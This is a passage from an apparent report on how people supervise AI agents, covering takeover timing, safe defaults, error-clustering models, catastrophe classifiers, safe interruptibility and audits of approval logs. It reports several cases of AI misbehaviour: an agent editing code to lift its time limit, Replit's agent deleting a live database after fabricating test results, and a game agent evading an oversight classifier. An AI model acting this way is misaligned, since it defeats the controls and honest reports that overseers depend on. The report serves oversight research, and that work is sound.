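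Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they know what is happening around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the final moment. Their placement of the other cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking back control.

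Liang (2025) notes that drivers with more time generally take longer to resume control but do it better, so a quick takeover may mean only that the driver had to hurry. A supervisor of coding agents can stop an agent much faster than they can understand what it has done. If stopping is safe, they can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards, without the same time limit.

An operator who is unaware of a danger can't use the time the machine has to respond to it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator was looking down until about a second before the crash. An alert at the first detection might have left enough time to brake.

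### Out of the loop

People who only watch a system can struggle to take over even if they have been paying attention. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked people to make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The system's role ranged from none to making every decision. The researchers then made the system fail.

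After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide. They had perceived the relevant information roughly as well as people who worked manually, but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this was most likely because they had shifted from actively working on a problem to passively watching the automation solve it. Situation awareness dropped less when people kept some control over the decisions.

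This suggests giving a supervisor a few real decisions during a long task, because approving dozens of routine commands leads to fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), when Claude Code stops by itself, the most common reason is to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of such stops). Making that choice may help the user stay involved, although the study did not test this.

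### When no one can respond in time

If an intervention would take longer than the time available, designers can let a machine respond first or make the harm happen more slowly.

Nuclear engineers design reactors so that operators don't have to step in immediately. German safety standards require a reactor's protection system to control the accidents it is designed for without any operator action for the first 30 minutes. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours without operator action, using gravity and natural circulation. Operators can use this time to work out what has happened. The delay also protects the plant from hasty interventions. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misread the instruments, thought there was too much water in the system and cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

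Stock exchanges slow the harm down by pausing trading. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close, trading on US stock exchanges usually stops for 15 minutes. A further fall to 13 percent triggers another halt, and at 20 percent the market closes for the day. Shorter pauses can also work. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, which is too short for a person to analyse a market but long enough to interrupt a chain of automatic trades. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

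A company can do the same for coding agents by making deletions take effect after 24 hours. Harm that would have taken a second then takes a day, so the supervisor's five-minute rounds are more than frequent enough to catch it. Perhaps only a small share of actions need such a delay. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agent actions through its public developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

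When a request does need an answer, the designer has to choose what happens if nobody gives one. A train's vigilance device sounds a warning if the driver hasn't touched the controls for a while, then applies the brakes if the driver still doesn't respond. In the running example, the best default depends on the request. The table uses the earlier figures of $2,000 for a harmful action and $5 for wrongly blocking a harmless one.

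| Unanswered request | Expected loss if it goes ahead | Expected loss if the system refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Average request | $10 | $5 |
| Flagged by the automatic check | $166 | Less than $5 |
| Not flagged | $1 | $5 |

With these numbers, the system should refuse flagged requests when nobody answers and allow the rest, except for any that could do unusually large damage.

The agent must not be able to change the default or the timer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which the company Sakana AI limited how long a scientific research agent's experiments could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. A timer that runs outside the agent's environment, under an account the agent cannot use, prevents this.

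### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a poor default if the system is partway through a task. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database may leave both copies unusable if someone interrupts it. Database engineers avoid this problem by grouping changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. A supervisor can then stop the agent at any moment without leaving a half-finished change behind.

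Even a manoeuvre meant to make a vehicle safe can cause harm. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over was a reasonable default, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car.

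People may also change their behaviour if they expect a halt. China introduced market-wide trading halts on 4 January 2016. They closed the market early twice in four days, and China then suspended them. The regulator acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell before trading stopped and so pushed prices closer to the limit. Similarly, a coding agent that expects to lose access might rush its remaining changes.

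A supervisor needs more than one way to intervene, such as blocking new actions while the current one finishes, making the agent read-only, returning to the last saved state, or cutting off all access at once. The people who build the system should decide in advance which is safe at each stage, because the supervisor will not have time to work it out.

### The Patriot shootings

The two fatal Patriot engagements that crews did not veto during the war in Iraq went wrong for different reasons. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

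The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that this crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the 15 seconds usually quoted for the veto. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew knew less about other aircraft in the area. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have given the crew new evidence as well as more time to think.

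The second fatal shooting, on 2 April, involved a misunderstanding about what the system would do by default. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), launchers were on standby as a precaution after the earlier incidents. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The officer meant to prepare for an engagement, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, hitting an American F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

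In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force, which advises the Pentagon, observed that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the system faced few enemy missiles but tens of thousands of friendly flights, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. Requiring the crew's consent before firing would have been a safer default for most of that war. But it would also have raised the risk of a real missile hitting the battery while the crew hesitated, so automatic fire might still have been right during a mass attack.

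### Errors that come in clusters

A supervisor who has more time can use an agent's recent behavior to decide when to step in. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results, which could have been a warning.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether knowing an agent's past errors helps predict later ones. They distinguish state errors, in which the agent gets a fact about its project or surroundings wrong, from action errors, in which it attempts something invalid. For example, an agent working on Microsoft's Azure software tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing from some code, although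 it had already inspected that code and the step was there.

They use a Hawkes process, a model originally developed for events that trigger further events. The expected rate of errors at any moment is a background rate plus a contribution from each past error, which fades with time:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

Here λᵢ(t) is the rate of errors of kind i at time t, and μᵢ is the background rate. The sums run over both kinds of error, j, and over the times s at which past errors of that kind occurred. φᵢⱼ is how much an error of kind j raises the rate of errors of kind i after a delay of t − s.

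As an invented example with a single kind of error, suppose an agent has a background rate of one error an hour. Each error adds ten an hour at first, and this addition shrinks by 63 percent every three minutes:

| Time since a single error | Expected errors per hour |
|---|---|
| Just after | 11 |
| 3 minutes | 4.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 |
| 15 minutes | 1.1 |

Just after an error, the chance of another in the next ten minutes is 48 percent, compared with 15 percent when there have been no recent errors. A second error immediately after the first would raise the error rate to 21 an hour.

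The supervisor should then look at this agent more often, though not 11 times as often. If each look takes the same effort and an error does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, the best interval between looks is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate. A supervisor who normally looks every five minutes should look about every minute and a half just after an error.

Yan and colleagues tested their model on two sets of records. The first, AgentLogs, contains logs of coding agents working on real software projects. They fitted the model to 85 sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. The second, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs of agents on artificial tasks with conflicting goals. It has no timestamps, so the model predicted whether each of 9,017 decisions would contain a failure, such as calling a tool that does not exist. On both sets, they compared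 the model with one that used the same contextual information but ignored past errors.

| | Gain from using past errors | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs: when errors occur | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs: when they occur and which kind | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench: whether a decision fails (per 1,000 decisions) | 4.2 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The gains are differences in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts data it has not seen. For the timing of errors in AgentLogs, a gain of 10.0 over 52 errors means the likelihood was about 21 percent higher per error on average.

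The evidence is encouraging but thin. Only 23 of the 52 test errors followed an earlier one in the same session. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the timing gain was only 1.9 (95 percent interval −2.1 to 6.5), and Yan and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Predicting errors from past errors also doesn't prove that one causes the next. A difficult task could produce several unrelated mistakes, and the comparison model had no direct measure of difficulty. A recent error would be a useful warning either way, but removing its effects would prevent later errors only if it was a cause of them.

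### A simulated supervisor

Yan and colleagues then simulated a supervisor who can take control of a project, check the agent's work and hand control back. The data do not directly support this part of the study, because its main mechanisms are assumptions. The researchers assumed that checking weakens the influence of past errors on later ones, that the supervisor learns of every error immediately, and that errors make the project's progress less predictable. They also chose the costs of human work and of each handover.

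A program learned by trial and error when to switch control. It became more inclined to take over after errors and to hand back after a quiet period, during which it also checked less. Its score combined the project's quality with the costs and risks of running it, and higher was better:

| | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
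| Switching, without their timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |

When the person started in control, a program that handed over control without considering when errors occurred did worse than one that never handed it over. Adaptive supervision may therefore be worthwhile only if the supervisor tracks recent errors.

The share of time under human control depended heavily on the assumptions:

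| | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Past errors half as influential | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Standard settings | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Past errors 1.5 times as influential | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |

These percentages aren't suitable for companies to copy, since nobody has measured the quantities behind them for real supervisors. The directions of the effects are more plausible. When human control was more burdensome, the person was in control less, which led to more errors. When past errors had more influence, the person took over much more, which slightly reduced errors.

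The simulation also has no emergency stop. The program sets how likely a switch is but not exactly when it happens, so even at the highest setting, a takeover takes on average 1/32 of the project, or 15 minutes in an eight-hour run. This mechanism suits decisions about who should work on the next part of a task, but stopping an agent that is deleting a database requires a separate stop button.

### How experienced users step in

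People who use coding agents a lot seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. In Anthropic's data, users who had completed 750 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in over 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share among new users. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. The data are from before automatic checking became the default.

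Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring. But someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the additional interruptions may replace refusals. The higher rate also doesn't show that experienced users prevent more harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). In 7 percent of cases, the user had already received enough help. A model classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not check them against the conversations because of privacy rules.

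Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that the agent has improved, but without other evidence they could equally mean that the supervisor is paying less attention.

Users also correct agents after a turn much more often than during one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but objected to the result after about 46 percent of prompts. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so there was often little time to interrupt. Correcting the result afterwards works for a badly written function, but not for an action that can't be undone,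 such as sending an email to a customer.

The two datasets differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted, but the developers in their dataset chose to share their work publicly and may not be typical. Until researchers explain the difference, a supervisor should not rely on an agent to stop when it is unsure.

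Developers say they want agents to pause in situations where they have had to step in before. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65 percent wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. Of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63 percent wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20 percent of the others. With such a pause, the agent asks the supervisor for a decision, so the supervisor doesn't have to notice the problem first.

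### Predicting when someone will step in

An agent could also learn to predict when its user is about to intervene, and ask first. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent. People stepped in to correct mistakes, state preferences they had left out, and help with pages the agent could not operate. Some rarely intervened. Others stepped in briefly and handed control back, took turns with the agent throughout, or took over late and finished the task themselves.

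The researchers trained models to predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. The best one was right 85.3 percent of the time. A rule that always predicts no intervention was also right 85.3 percent of the time, because people intervened in only about one step in seven. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of interventions the model predicted with the share of its predicted interventions that happened. The best model scored 0.30 out of 1, and a rule that always predicts an intervention scored 0.26.

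Even so, 16 people who used an agent with these predictions rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than participants had rated the original. Only four of them had used both versions, so some of the difference may come from having different participants. The model also learned to predict when people step in rather than when they should, so a model trained on supervisors who miss dangerous commands would learn not to flag those commands.

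### Signs that justify stepping in

A supervisor who watches several agents needs signs they can read quickly. Passi and Singh describe a biologist who used a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs to check an agent's analysis. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so a glance could reveal that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph would still have looked plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

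The signs below are based on the incidents and surveys described here, but nobody has tested them as a set. As with the override threshold, weak evidence is enough to justify stopping the agent when doing so is safe and causes little disruption.

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| The agent is changing something outside its task | Stop it and check what has changed |
| It tries to weaken a limit or switch off a test | Cut its access and restore the limit |
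| It makes a claim that contradicts a file it has read | Pause before any step that relies on the claim |
| It keeps repeating a step that fails | Pause it and supply the missing information |
| It makes a second error within a few minutes | Take over, or check each step for a while |
| It is about to do something irreversible that the plan did not mention | Hold that action and ask why it is necessary |

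A strange-looking method is not enough reason to step in if the agent is working on a separate copy and the supervisor can check the result later. Stepping in also takes attention away from the other agents. If the supervisor in the running example spends ten minutes on one agent while the others keep sending requests at the usual rate, about nine requests build up, and clearing them takes nearly 15 minutes.

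### Handing control back

A quiet period is some evidence that an agent is ready to continue, but it may mean little if the agent did no work during it. In the model by Yan and colleagues, the effect of an error fades with time, but in practice a false claim can remain in the agent's notes for the whole session. The supervisor should find the false claim, correct it and check whether later work relied on it. If that is too difficult, it may be safer to start a new session with a short, accurate summary.

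Before handing control back to the agent, the supervisor should be able to say what state the work is in and what the agent should do next. The agent also needs to know what the supervisor changed, or it may undo the correction. It can restart with fewer permissions and a checkpoint after its first step, then regain its other permissions if that step goes well. This limits the damage if the supervisor has misjudged the cause of the problem.

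Repeated handovers disrupt people too. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If a task has only ten minutes left, the supervisor may do better to finish it than to explain it to the agent again. If the supervisor has to step in several times in a day for the same agent, it should get smaller tasks or narrower permissions before it continues.

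## Turning past decisions into rules and training

A supervisor who keeps making the same decision can save time by turning it into a rule or using it to train the system. Suppose 60 of the 480 daily requests in the running example are for permission to delete folders of generated files that the agent can easily rebuild. A rule allowing these deletions would save the supervisor 40 minutes a day and cut the mean wait for other requests from 80 seconds to 56. But the rule would also repeat any mistake in the decisions behind it, and the supervisor would no longer see the requests that could reveal the mistake.

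### Teaching a classifier to block catastrophes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could supervise an agent for a few hours and then leave. Their agents learned to play Atari games through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Such an agent normally has to cause a disaster before it can learn to avoid one.

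The researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. The experiment then had three steps:

1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The system recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
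2. The researchers trained an image classifier to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
3. The classifier replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out catastrophes.

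The method failed in Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. This probably looked too different from the training examples for the classifier to recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

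The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. With the retrained classifier, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, in Pong apparently because they gradually forgot the penalty and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. A filter may therefore have to stay in place even after an agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

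### How much human time this takes

The person has to watch until the system has recorded enough catastrophes to train the classifier:

human time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, a person had to watch for a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). The total was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one catastrophe per 100,000 decisions, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

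In the running example, the supervisor would need 50 working days to see 120 harmful requests. A supervisor who catches 17 percent of them would need 294 days to refuse 120. In that time, the supervisor would also approve nearly 600 harmful requests, which the classifier would learn to treat as safe. Harmful commands are also much more varied than paddle positions, so 120 examples would probably be too few.

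As one remedy, Saunders and colleagues suggest looking for catastrophes deliberately, for instance in a simulation. Another is to have the person explain each block, so that the classifier needs fewer examples. The person could also watch only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation.

### Asking for help within a budget

Robotics researchers have developed this last idea. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to imitate a person's demonstrations and to hand over control when a situation was novel or risky. They measured novelty by training several versions of the robot's control program on different samples of the demonstrations and checking how much the versions disagreed about what to do. They measured risk by estimating the robot's chance of completing the task. A familiar situation can still be risky, such as when the robot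 is trying to place a ring over a post and the ring jams against the post's side. The person's actions after each handover became new training data.

The supervisor sets a budget for help requests, such as 1 percent of time steps. The robot then asks for help when its novelty or risk score is higher than 99 percent of past scores. In one test, novelty led to requests in 1.15 percent of steps and risk in 0.79 percent, so the total was nearly twice the budget.

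After training on the ring task, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. A robot trained with a person choosing when to step in succeeded in 57, and one trained without interventions succeeded in 24. When the robot used only novelty or only risk to decide when to ask for help, it succeeded in 49. The robot asked for help less often than people chose to intervene, but each intervention lasted longer, so people performed about twice as many actions per successful attempt.

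Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. When the robots asked for help, participants intervened 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, even though participants also played a card-matching game between requests. When participants had to watch the robots and decide for themselves when to intervene, they intervened 10.6 times and the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divided ten supervisors among 100 simulated robots. Its method assigns supervisors first to robots that are stuck, then to those that are uncertain, then to those likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can give demonstrations that improve the whole fleet. Under this method, the robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human time as they did under the other methods tested.

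The simulated supervisors were programs with perfect situation awareness and no delay when switching between robots. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. One reason was that people chose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which left the robot uncertain about which to copy even though it didn't need help.

Similar budgets now exist for language-model agents. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They measured how much of the user's attention each question took, counting one unit per question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and another if it was not worth asking. The table compares results with limited and unlimited questions.

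| Questions allowed per task | Attention cost saved | Benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total score, but they could earn much of that score without asking anything. Simply telling them to ask sparingly reduced the attention they required by only 16 percent.

The best limit on an agent's questions depends on how well it asks them. On telecom tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the others did best with a limit of one.

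Checking each question against a record of what the user had already said reduced the agents' demands on the user's attention by another 13 percent, with little loss of reward. Checking questions without this record made results worse for the same demand on attention. On shopping tasks, the check sometimes treated options listed on a product page as the user's preferences and blocked useful questions. Requiring a specific reason for each blocked question mostly fixed this.

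When the budget ran out, agents carried on without asking. That is acceptable when the question is about shoe size, but not when an agent needs permission to delete a database. The study did not count confirmations required by the company's rules against the budget, and a supervisor should likewise exempt approvals of dangerous actions from any budget.

### Predicting what a person would allow

An agent could also skip a question by predicting the answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide, for example, whether it could give their passport details to a travel-booking tool. People could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". A program then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers, the answers of similar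 people, and information such as their age and attitude to privacy.

| Person's history | Correct predictions | "Never" predicted as "always" | "Always" predicted as "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4–16 queries | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

A query is a task, such as booking a flight, that can involve several decisions about data. Using history from one to four queries improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mostly by preventing needless refusals and far less often by preventing unwanted sharing.

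About 69 percent of the answers were "always", so a program that ignored every refusal and shared everything would have beaten the 66.9 percent accuracy. Even with the full history, the tested program would have shared data in 15 of every 100 cases where the person had said "never". The person can reverse a wrong refusal but usually can't take back data the agent has already sent.

The program's most confident predictions were correct 94.4 percent of the time but covered only 26 percent of requests. If it acted only on those, the person would still have to answer the rest. Wu and colleagues also counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers, which left out the cases where people wanted to decide again next time.

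### What interruptions teach an agent

An agent that keeps learning while people supervise it also learns from their interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

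An agent may also learn to seek interruptions by getting into trouble, if the person who takes over always finishes the hardest part of the task and the agent still receives the reward.

Deleting interrupted attempts from the training data can itself introduce bias. If people interrupt a method mainly when it is going wrong, the remaining attempts will make the method look safer than it is.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour:

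INT(π) = θI × πᴵᴺᵀ + (1 − θI) × π

Here π is the agent's own policy, its rule for choosing actions, and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. The number I, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect.

An agent is safely interruptible if it can still learn the best policy for the original task, however people interrupt it. More precisely, for any choice of I and πᴵᴺᵀ, there must be a way of raising θ towards 1 over time such that:

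V(best policy) − V(π) → 0

V is the future reward expected from the situations the interrupted agent has reached, assuming no further interruptions. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. Under either version, the agent learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether a learning algorithm meets this definition can depend on one term in its calculations. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward r and the value Q of the next action, which they discount by a factor γ:

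- Q-learning: r + γ × (Q of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the next action actually taken)

Sarsa is not safely interruptible, because its estimate includes the effect of the interruption when a person forces the next action. Q-learning is safely interruptible, because it uses the best next action whatever the person does. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa is too, if it is changed slightly to use the action the agent would have chosen itself.

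The proofs for these algorithms assume a limited world in which the agent can reach every situation and keeps trying every action. To keep exploring, the agent must sometimes ignore an interruption. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it would still ignore about 7 percent of valid stop signals after a million steps. It would ignore fewer under other schedules, but a dangerous machine needs to stop every time it is told to.

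Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily meet the definition. These include the policy-gradient methods that developers often use to train language models, so the result offers no guarantee for most of today's agents.

The definition also assumes that the agent's reward is already correct. If a supervisor stops a coding agent from deleting a colleague's files, the agent should learn from it, just as the Atari agents were supposed to learn from their penalties. But the agent should not learn that its task was wrong if the supervisor stops it because a server needs maintenance. A record of interruptions therefore needs to include the reason for each one.

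### Errors in the record of past decisions

A tired supervisor's approval is weak evidence that an action is safe, which limits what a log of such approvals can show. In the running example, the average request has a 0.50 percent chance of being harmful before review. If a supervisor wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless requests and catches 17 percent of harmful ones, an approved request still has a 0.42 percent chance of being harmful. With the same refusal rate but a catch rate of 5 percent, the chance is 0.48 percent.

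Repeated approvals can also be weak evidence that an action is safe. If a type of action is always harmful and the supervisor has a 5 percent chance of catching it each time, there is a 36 percent chance that they will approve it 20 times in a row. A tool that offers to allow an action permanently after 20 approvals could therefore create a rule from approvals the supervisor gave out of fatigue.

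Refusals can also be bad training data for a classifier. At a catch rate of 17 percent, this supervisor would refuse about 12 harmless requests for every harmful one it refused, so the classifier would mostly learn to repeat the supervisor's false alarms.

Some bad decisions come from misplaced trust rather than hurry. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people who wrongly believed that a task required certain data agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time. A program that predicted these decisions perfectly would share the same unnecessary data.

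Training should give more weight to decisions that the supervisor made early in a session or after opening the diff, and to decisions that later results confirmed. Someone should also recheck the refusals and a sample of the approvals. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels, which suggests that rechecking can be worthwhile.

Careful labels do not help with cases that nobody examines, and this problem affects learned rules as much as filters. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, an agent that checks whether users of TikTok Pay, a payment service, match people on watchlists. ARIA answers a set of questions about its own reasoning, rates its confidence, and consults an expert if the rating is moderate or low and its budget allows. The expert therefore never sees cases where ARIA is confident but wrong.

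A system can also apply a sound decision too widely. One person in the permission study generally shared data about travel, health and their smart home, but not about finance, shopping or social life. The program was right about this person only 49 percent of the time, because it wrongly applied answers from some areas to others. Similarly, someone who approves one Python script has not judged what other scripts will do.

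### Writing a standing rule

ARIA stores experts' advice in a format that also suits a supervisor's rules. Each entry shows when it was added, when it was last checked or changed, and whether it is valid, potentially outdated or superseded. When new advice contradicts an old entry, ARIA changes the old entry's status and can prompt an expert to resolve the conflict.

The more damage a rule could allow, the more evidence it needs. If a wrongly deleted folder costs $20 to rebuild and a review costs $2, reviewing such deletions is worthwhile only if more than 10 percent are harmful. If 30 careful reviews find no harm, we can be about 95 percent sure that the rate is below that. For an action that could cause $2,000 of damage, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and the same confidence requires about 3,000 reviews. Rules should therefore allow easily undone actions first. A rule that blocks an action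 needs much less evidence, and one well-understood refusal may be enough if the agent can easily find another way.

The following procedure combines these ideas, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. **Choose a decision that recurs.** The supervisor looks for requests that take up a lot of time and can do little damage.
2. **Recheck past cases.** For the deletion rule, this means examining at least 30 past deletions and what happened afterwards, without relying on the original approvals.
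3. **Write a narrow scope.** The rule states the action, the place, the agent and the conditions, and lists what it does not cover.
4. **Try it on old requests.** The supervisor checks every request that the rule would have allowed but someone refused, and narrows the rule if the refusal was right.
5. **Set an expiry date.** The rule also ends early if the agent, its permissions or the owner of the files changes.
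6. **Review a random sample.** The reviewer looks at what each action did as well as at the request.
7. **Suspend the rule after a harmful case.** The supervisor finds out whether the scope was too wide or the original decision was wrong before restoring it.

For the generated folders, the rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed action | Delete a folder of generated files |
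| Scope | Folders that the same agent created during its current task, in its own copy of the project |
| Not covered | Shared folders, files that a person has edited, and links to other locations |
| Reason | The agent can rebuild the folder in two minutes |
| Added by | The supervisor, after checking 30 past deletions |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when a new version of the agent arrives |
| Sample for review | Three of the 60 deletions each day |

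Checking the sample takes two minutes a day, at 40 seconds per request. If the share of harmful deletions rose to 10 percent, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one within ten working days. If nobody renews the rule before it expires, these requests go back to the supervisor.

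## Testing whether the supervision works

A log of approvals does not show which harmful requests a supervisor missed, so to judge whether the oversight is real, an auditor has to measure how many harmful actions and how many harmless ones the supervisor stops.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing

Suppose three supervisors in the running example each approve 97 percent of requests, the same share as users of Claude Code. Each refuses about 14 of the 480 requests a day:

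| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Harmful actions allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 90% | 2.6% | 3.23 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers did early on | 17% | 2.9% | 0.94 | 1.42 | 2.0 |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.88 | 2.3 |

Here d′ is the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, and c puts a number on the criterion. A higher c means that the supervisor wants more evidence before refusing:

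c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the second supervisor, z is −0.95 for the catch rate and −1.89 for the false-alarm rate, so d′ is 0.94 and c is 1.42. A c of zero means the supervisor misses harmful requests at the same rate as they refuse harmless ones.

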